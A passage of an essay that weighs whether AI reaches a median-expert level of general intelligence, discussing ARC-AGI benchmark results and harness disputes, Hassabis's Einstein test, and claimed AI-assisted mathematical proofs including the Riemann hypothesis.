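The numerator is large when the test differs a lot from anything the system was trained on, and the denominator grows with the system's prior knowledge and its training. A developer who raises a score by adding training data therefore raises the system's skill, but not necessarily its intelligence in this sense.

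*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer can use a large training set to prepare a model for a test. The developer asks a model to invent tasks like those in the test, solve them, and check the answers automatically, then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After perhaps millions of tasks, almost any task in the test is close to one the model has practised. The model gains a real skill, but that skill may not extend beyond the kind of task it practised.

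Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch, using only the coloured-grid puzzles of Chollet's first test. After about four hours on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public test puzzles. On the harder second version it solved about 17%. The network can't write a sentence, so a high score on one kind of puzzle doesn't require general intelligence.

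This matters less for the median-expert threshold than it may seem, because the threshold measures performance regardless of how the system achieved it. If developers could train an agent on practically every kind of office work, it could match the median expert even if it were a poor learner. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that current reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. But collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so the paper predicts that automation will come first where it is profitable.

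The paper also claims that human reasoning, unlike a model's, isn't limited by knowledge of the field. This seems overstated, since a good tax lawyer is usually a poor judge of bridge designs. People do seem able to become useful in a new field after relatively few examples, and Chollet's definition measures this ability.

### Hassabis's "Einstein test"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects much more of AGI than efficient learning. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks Marcus transcribes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the scientists and artists people most admire. It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than solving one, and create a new genre of art instead of imitating old ones. It would also need physical skills. He thought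 today's systems were nowhere near this, and Marcus agrees with both the definition and the assessment.

In February, Hassabis proposed a test for such originality. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* reports that he would train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could invent general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as saying that a system that succeeded would be AGI.

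The cutoff is necessary because current models were trained on many explanations of relativity, so nobody can tell whether they could have discovered it on their own. People have started trying such experiments. 金融界's *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026) reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 to try to discover light quanta and both theories of relativity. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* describes the same line of research on models trained only on historical text.

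A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a frontier model, and the model might have too little data to reason well about anything. A success would need scrutiny too, since the people who write the prompts know the answer and could unintentionally hint at it. The 1911 cutoff is also fairly generous, because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is central to general relativity.

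*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect failure. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. He argues that Einstein had too few data for induction and that deduction can't supply its own premises, so the discovery required abduction. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of the "jump" to those assumptions.

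The history supports this argument's claim that discovery takes more than induction and deduction, but it doesn't show that language models can't do the rest. Doctors and mechanics also use abduction when they infer a hidden cause from a few symptoms, and models can do this in ordinary cases. If a model can't make Einstein's jump, it is more likely because the jump goes so far beyond existing ideas than because the model can't do abduction at all.

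### Three grades of novelty

Chollet and Hassabis both want AI to handle new problems, but they mean very different things by "new". It helps to separate three grades.

| Grade | An example from insurance | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A new instance of a known kind | A burst-pipe claim from a new customer | Office assignments such as GDPval's |
| A problem new to the model | A dispute that needs a method absent from the training data | Private puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI |
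| An idea new to everyone | The first workable method of pricing a risk nobody could insure before | Original research, or the Einstein test |

The main reply to Hassabis is that the median expert rarely has an idea that is new to everyone. Most accountants never invent an accounting principle, and most physicists never produce a theory that survives, let alone one like general relativity. According to the Greek site NewsNowGR, Elon Musk similarly objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test describes superintelligence, not general human intelligence. The objection is right for the median-expert threshold, because an agent could match half of living physicists at their work and still fail the Einstein test, as nearly all of them would.

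Chollet's side can reasonably reply that ordinary jobs constantly present workers with problems they haven't seen before. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as challenges that agents also face in real-world tasks. A claims handler, for example, may have to deal with a product that didn't exist when the company wrote the policy, or with two rules that contradict each other. An agent that can handle only problems like those in its training data will keep getting stuck on such cases.

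The strength of the rejoinder depends on two things that people often overlook. First, a problem that is new to the worker may not be new to the model. A junior lawyer can often look up an unfamiliar kind of dispute in a textbook, and that textbook was probably in the model's training data. Second, much of what makes a workplace unfamiliar is missing information, such as which manager approves unusual payments. Once the agent has that information, it can use a method it has already learned. Only problems that need an unfamiliar method require novel reasoning, and the tests of office work don't report results for these separately.

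It is also hard to know which problems are new to a model. Developers don't publish their full training data, and a problem that was new to last year's model may be routine for this year's.

### When one step in ten is unfamiliar

A small share of unfamiliar work can matter a lot if the rest depends on it. Suppose handling an insurance claim takes ten steps, such as reading the policy, checking the photographs and calculating the payment. On average, one step in ten requires a method new to the agent, and these steps occur at random. The agent does every familiar step as well as the median claims handler but fails every unfamiliar one. A failed step blocks the rest of the claim.

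If we count steps, the agent can do 90% of the work. If we count finished claims, it succeeds only when all ten steps are familiar, which happens 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). More generally, if the agent solves a share $q$ of the unfamiliar steps, the share of $n$-step claims it finishes is

$$(0.9 + 0.1q)^n$$

| Steps per claim | Agent solves no unfamiliar steps | Solves half of them | Solves four in five |
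|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |

An agent that learns to solve half of the unfamiliar steps raises the share of steps it can do by only five percentage points, but it finishes 60% of the ten-step claims instead of 35%. A modest ability to solve new problems can therefore greatly increase the share of whole tasks an agent finishes.

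The result depends heavily on assuming that unfamiliar steps occur at random. If they all occur in the same tenth of claims, the agent finishes the other 90%, however long those claims are. The pattern in real offices is probably somewhere in between, because a claim that is odd in one respect is often odd in others.

A person could also do just the unfamiliar steps. If each takes four times as long as a familiar one, that person would need about 31% of the hours it would take to do everything. But this only works if the agent detects that a step is unfamiliar and stops. If it carries on with the nearest familiar method, it will produce a claim that looks finished but is wrong.

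### Coloured grids: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

To test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, researchers need problems it can't have seen. Chollet therefore invented puzzles with unusual rules and kept some of them private. He released the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper.

Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small grids with cells in up to ten colours. Within a puzzle, the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be that coloured cells fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the guiding principle as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

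People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which was released in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its rules involve several steps or depend on what a symbol means in context. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average tester got only about 60% right, so the often-quoted human score of 100% reflects the group's combined results rather than a typical person's score.

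AI made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The breakthrough came in December 2024 with an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

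The same pattern repeated faster on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored about 3% in April 2025. By November 2025, GPT-5.1 had reached 17.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 31.1%, and Gemini's slower Deep Think mode 45.1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

| Date | Best ARC-AGI-1 score | Best ARC-AGI-2 score | Best ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
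| 2020 | About 20% | | |
| December 2024 | 88% | | |
| April 2025 | | About 3% | |
| November 2025 | | 45.1% | |
| March 2026 | | | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 98.5% | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% (standard harness), 99.95% (adapter) |
| November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 81.2% (standard harness), 100% (adapter) |

The foundation suspects that part of this improvement came from the data developers trained their models on, whether or not they intended it. When it checked Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The puzzles use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt included neither the numbering nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show how much that training raised the score.

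Special-purpose systems have caught up too. In the foundation's yearly competition, entries must run offline on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A high score on these puzzles can now come from a strong general model, a small specialised one, or something in between.

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

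ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple games that don't tell the player what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. On later levels, the player has to combine what they learned on earlier ones.

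To keep the games unfamiliar, the foundation left out words, numbers and recognisable objects. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practising on the public games should help less.

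Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't mean that everyone can solve every game. The rule allows games that eight of ten testers failed to finish, so it doesn't guarantee Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%.

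The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because Chollet's definition is about learning from little experience. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

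Under this scoring, an AI that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, while one that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 67%. A low score can therefore mean either that the AI failed to understand the games or that it understood them slowly.

At launch, though, the scores were so low that the models had clearly understood almost nothing. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5%. It would have scored this much by completing only the first, easiest level at human speed in about one game in 13. (Its score had been 0.25% under the original rules, which used the second-best of the ten testers as the baseline, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains.)

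The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how models failed that spring. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its sixth move that it could rotate the container and pour paint, but never worked out the purpose of these actions. GPT-5.5 classified another game as probably the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves on that guess. This looks a lot like what critics had predicted, that models would detect details but fall back on something familiar from their training data.

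Scores on the test then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score. Alberto found it strange that a model able to help with unsolved mathematics could do so badly at simple games, but he said models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and The Decoder reports that it translated games into algebraic notation without being asked.

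Models that do well on the earlier ARC-AGI tests can still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's autumn results, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. This pattern could be due to extra practice on grid puzzles, or to the greater difficulty of remembering and planning over a long game. Harnesses may account for some of the gap between these models and the leaders, because GPT-6's listed result uses its more favourable harness.

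### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally wanted to test models with almost no harness. Its prompt told the model only that it was playing a game and should try to win, and the model's visible reply carried over to the next turn. This made sense because custom harnesses don't transfer reliably to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. On one version of another game, it raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different one the score stayed at 0%.

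Zeng, Wang and colleagues later built a more general harness, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write a program that simulates the game, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan with the program. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reported about 99% on the public games. This result isn't comparable with the official scores because the public games are easier, ARC Prize did not verify the runs, and the team repeated low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

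OpenAI raised a different objection in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran the test with two settings from its API, one that kept the reasoning between moves and another, called compaction, that summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet agreed that general settings available to all customers were fair if testers reported them along with the cost, but he thought harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format should be off limits.

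By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize was reporting scores from two test setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
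| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting matters a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This suggests that Astra's main problem with the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out, rather than working it out. Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The scores alone can't confirm this. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, as expected if it no longer had to repeat earlier reasoning.

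The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. It also shows that Astra can learn many unfamiliar games using only its own notes. It isn't a good estimate of the best an agent can do, since few people would run one in a way that discards its reasoning after every step.

The 99.9% result is more relevant to the claim that agents can match people, because agents include a harness and this one wasn't built for the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their actions even once AI could finish the games. It says this was wrong for frontier models, which play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

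GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon show a similar gap between harnesses, with Faisal reporting scores of 49.8% and 97.5% for Gemini. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result with the standard harness, at 81.2%. So the strongest models can now solve problems that are new to them, at least in small artificial worlds, which makes it very hard to defend the claim that language models only retrieve familiar methods.

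OpenAI could, however, have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, in which case its efficiency would partly reflect practice, which Chollet wanted to rule out. The private games make simple memorisation unlikely, but Astra could still have practised working out unfamiliar games in general. Efficiency can also be measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

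### What ARC Prize says the result does not show

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't regard it as proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas real work is often complicated and open-ended. A player who copies the picture in the painting game knows immediately that the level is over, while a consultant who advises a client on strategy may never find out whether the advice was good.

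Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, draws a contrast with an experiment on open-ended research, in which agents spent six days on each project, kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and wrote papers that reviewers rejected. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas, which would shift the series from problems the model hasn't seen towards ideas that nobody has had before.

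### A sceptical argument from 2025

In spring 2025, a writer on an internet forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. One of the main reasons was that the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles ordinary people could solve. The writer called this clear evidence that models were far from human-level general intelligence, and expected them to be only somewhat better in two years. The writer also expected ARC-AGI-2 and its successor to be reminders of how far models had to go, but said a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was AGI.

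About 15 months later, the best ARC-AGI-2 score had risen from 3% to over 90%. The best ARC-AGI-3 score then rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, if we count results that used the adapter. One reader had replied at the time that models might suddenly become good at such puzzles within a generation or two, as they had on other tests, which is close to what happened.

The later scores don't refute the prediction about 2030. They do refute the forecast of slow improvement, and they remove one of the main reasons for the prediction. It isn't enough to reply that a high score was never supposed to prove AGI. If a low score makes AGI by 2030 less likely, a high score has to make it more likely, because the probability before the test is an average of the two possibilities:

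$$P(A) = P(A \mid \text{low})\,P(\text{low}) + P(A \mid \text{high})\,P(\text{high})$$

Suppose someone in 2025 gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and gave models a 20% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-2 within 18 months. If continued failure would have lowered the 10% to 8%, success should raise it to 18%. These numbers are made up, but anyone who treated the low scores as important evidence against AGI by 2030 should have raised their estimate noticeably when the scores rose.

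Puzzle scores don't address the forum writer's other reasons for doubt, including expert surveys and AI's small effect on productivity. But a sceptic who wants to show that models can't cope with unfamiliar problems now has to find examples in longer, more open-ended work.

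## Original results in mathematics and science

Research is more open-ended than games or office assignments because nobody knows in advance whether a solution can be found. Since May 2026, AI companies have claimed hundreds of original results, mostly in mathematics. These results help show whether language models can do more than reuse their training data, which can't contain a solution nobody had found. But some of the claims may be false, and "AI made a discovery" can mean that a model did nearly everything or that it filled in the details for a specialist who already knew the approach.

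### How to judge a claimed discovery

1. Is it correct, and has anyone outside the company confirmed this?
2. Is it new? The answer may sit in an obscure paper, or in material that someone gave the model.
3. Who chose the problem, and who chose the approach?
4. How many attempts did it take, including the failures, and what did they cost?
5. Does it open further work?

It usually takes years to tell whether a result is consequential. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that an AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematics. A consequential result might settle an old question or connect seemingly unrelated areas.

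How much a success reveals about a model's ability depends on how many problems the model tried. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, at a stated computing cost of about $2,000, or $200 each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). If that figure left out failed runs that cost as much as successful ones, and the model failed on 49 problems for every one it solved, the real cost would be $10,000 per result. This would still be cheap, but a model that solves one problem in 50 is much weaker than one that solves everything it tries.

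It also affects how far we can trust whoever checks the results. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct. If a checker accepts every correct attempt, and also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted results that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Wrong attempts the checker accepts | Half of attempts correct | 1 in 100 correct | 1 in 10,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
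| 5% | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

A referee who lets through 5% of wrong papers does a good job when half the papers are right. The same referee is nearly useless for checking a model that is right once in 100 attempts, because five out of six accepted papers would be wrong. A computer that almost never accepts a wrong proof is still reliable when only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A company can therefore run a model thousands of times on a mathematical problem and keep the one success, but it can't safely do this in a field where only people judge the results.

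### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859:

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all these other points have real part ½. They matter because they determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to

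$$\left|\,\pi(x)-\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}\,\right|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

for some constant $C$. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the integral gives an estimate that is off by about 130. Nearly all mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but nobody had a recognised proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found one. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. The check is just as strict when the code is ugly or a language model wrote all of it.

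A day later, the two bodies behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026). The checking went roughly like this:

1. Members of the two communities compiled all 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science (2026).
2. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's final theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.
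3. They confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.
4. They exported the proof to an inert file, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere, and ran several separately written checkers on it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

The comparison with Mathlib addresses the most obvious risk with a computer-checked proof, which is that it proves something other than the intended statement. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, warned that this has to be checked when using Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement to suit the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University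 of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors. This is better evidence of correctness than most published theorems have, since they usually rest on the judgement of a few referees. The joint certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge's library also includes a claimed proof of a generalised version for a larger family of functions.

The proof also seems to be new. On the same day, a 900-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and doesn't consider it fit for submission yet. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, finds it credible and says its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before, but since the approaches differ, Claude can't simply have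 reproduced his argument.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Anthropic had already tried the problem with Claude in the summer. Jarred Sumner posed it and guided the investigation, according to the resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis but found a new result on a related question, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. Anthropic didn't expect existing techniques to prove it, according to Sözcü's *Türk matematikçi 167 yıllık soruyu çözdü*.

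Alpöge worked on the successful attempt from 6 October to 16 November with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. In his account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

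We have only Alpöge's word for this division of labour, and Anthropic had floated on the stock market that same week, so the company had a lot to gain from a story in which Claude did the hardest part. The size of the code partly supports his account, since seventeen million lines in six weeks is about 400,000 a day, which no person could write. He is also unlikely to have let other mathematicians criticise him for failing to understand the key steps if he had secretly devised them himself.

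It is much less clear how far someone without Alpöge's training would have got. He wrote his doctoral thesis under a Fields medalist, and his choice of approach may have ruled out many dead ends. Less expert people have had success with smaller problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old whose own AI pipeline, run from a laptop, has solved combinatorial conjectures. A useful experiment would be to give the same version of Claude to several mathematicians of different ability and ask each to prove a theorem of similar difficulty.

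The cost is uncertain too. NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) relays a BBC-reported estimate that AI developers have spent tens of millions of dollars on computing for prestigious mathematical problems. The summer attempt at this problem failed, and there may have been other failed attempts.

### How far people understand the proof

Alpöge released no conventional paper. He said a version in ordinary language had come to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated the number, but he later said it was a joke and apologised. He admitted that the code "is full of garbage". He thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

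The proof has shrunk quickly since then. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED Japan that mathematicians could probably get it below 10,000 pages, and possibly below 1,000. By 27 November, Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten the 17 million lines of Lean as about 76,000, and the shorter version had passed several independent checks. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the argument. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says distils the argument's logical core. The note is only days old, and no journal has yet published a complete human-readable account.

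According to early reviewers, a core idea of the proof is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures to the ordinary integers. Those conjectures include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems, which Pierre Deligne proved in 1974. Mathematicians had long hoped to extend the methods this way, but nobody had succeeded.

Some mathematicians were angry about how Alpöge released the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish something he didn't fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the point of mathematics is to explain why something is true and that this proof doesn't do that at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing that the work on the hypothesis can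 now begin. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who went further than the other critics. She compared the proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement but has nothing to do with mountaineering. She may be right about what mathematics is for, but the median-expert threshold depends on what a system can do, and this system did produce the proof.

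The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules were from "a pre-AI era". The rules require an eligible publication, at least two years of scrutiny afterward, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore can't make an award before the end of 2028, and its continued listing of the problem as open doesn't mean it doubts the proof.

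### Other results in mathematics

In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These results show that a model can do very hard mathematics when somebody else has chosen the question, but they aren't discoveries, because the people who set the problems know the answers. Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which shows how often specialists make mistakes when nothing checks their work automatically.

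The first fairly famous open problem solved by a language model was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI system disproved it by finding a counterexample. Searching for counterexamples suits models well because one good construction is enough to disprove a conjecture, although proving that the construction works can still be hard.

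Navier–Stokes was a much bigger claim. The equations describe how the velocity $u$ of a fluid changes with its pressure $p$, its viscosity $\nu$ and any outside force $f$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had settled this in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Sözcü reports that OpenAI used over 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. Mathematicians were more cautious about this claim than about the later Riemann proof, partly because some people accused OpenAI of giving others too little credit, and partly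 because human experts hadn't confirmed the result.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the same equations. They claim that the fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force ($f=0$). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released by late November, so outsiders couldn't check all of it.

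OpenAI released far more results at once on 6 October. The Next Web counts 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377 results. These sources are probably counting different things, since one result can take several manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

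The best known of them are claimed proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), one manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and another gives a boundary of 11/12. The full hypothesis puts the boundary at ½, which, ignoring logarithmic factors, limits the error in counting the primes up to $10^{24}$ to about $10^{12}$. A boundary of 7/8 allows an error of about $10^{21}$. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier work with Radziwiłł contributed to the proof, said in October that he believed the 11/12 version was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. Radziwiłł has since reduced a 49-page argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. The original length evidently came from how the model wrote the argument, and the idea was quite simple.

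On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains those that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VNP includes all of VP, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that it is larger. The standard examples are the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. There is a fast method for calculating the determinant of a large table, but nobody has found one for the permanent, and the conjecture implies that none exists.

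Lean accepted both proofs, but this is weaker evidence than it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the mathematical claims. If a definition in the code left out a condition, Lean could have verified a correct proof of something much easier. To rule this out, an expert would need to read the definitions, which takes far less time than reading the proof. It would be reassuring if two companies reached the same conclusion independently, but both could have made similar mistakes in translating the mathematics into Lean.

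### Sciences without automatic checking

There is much less evidence of original results outside mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers read the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

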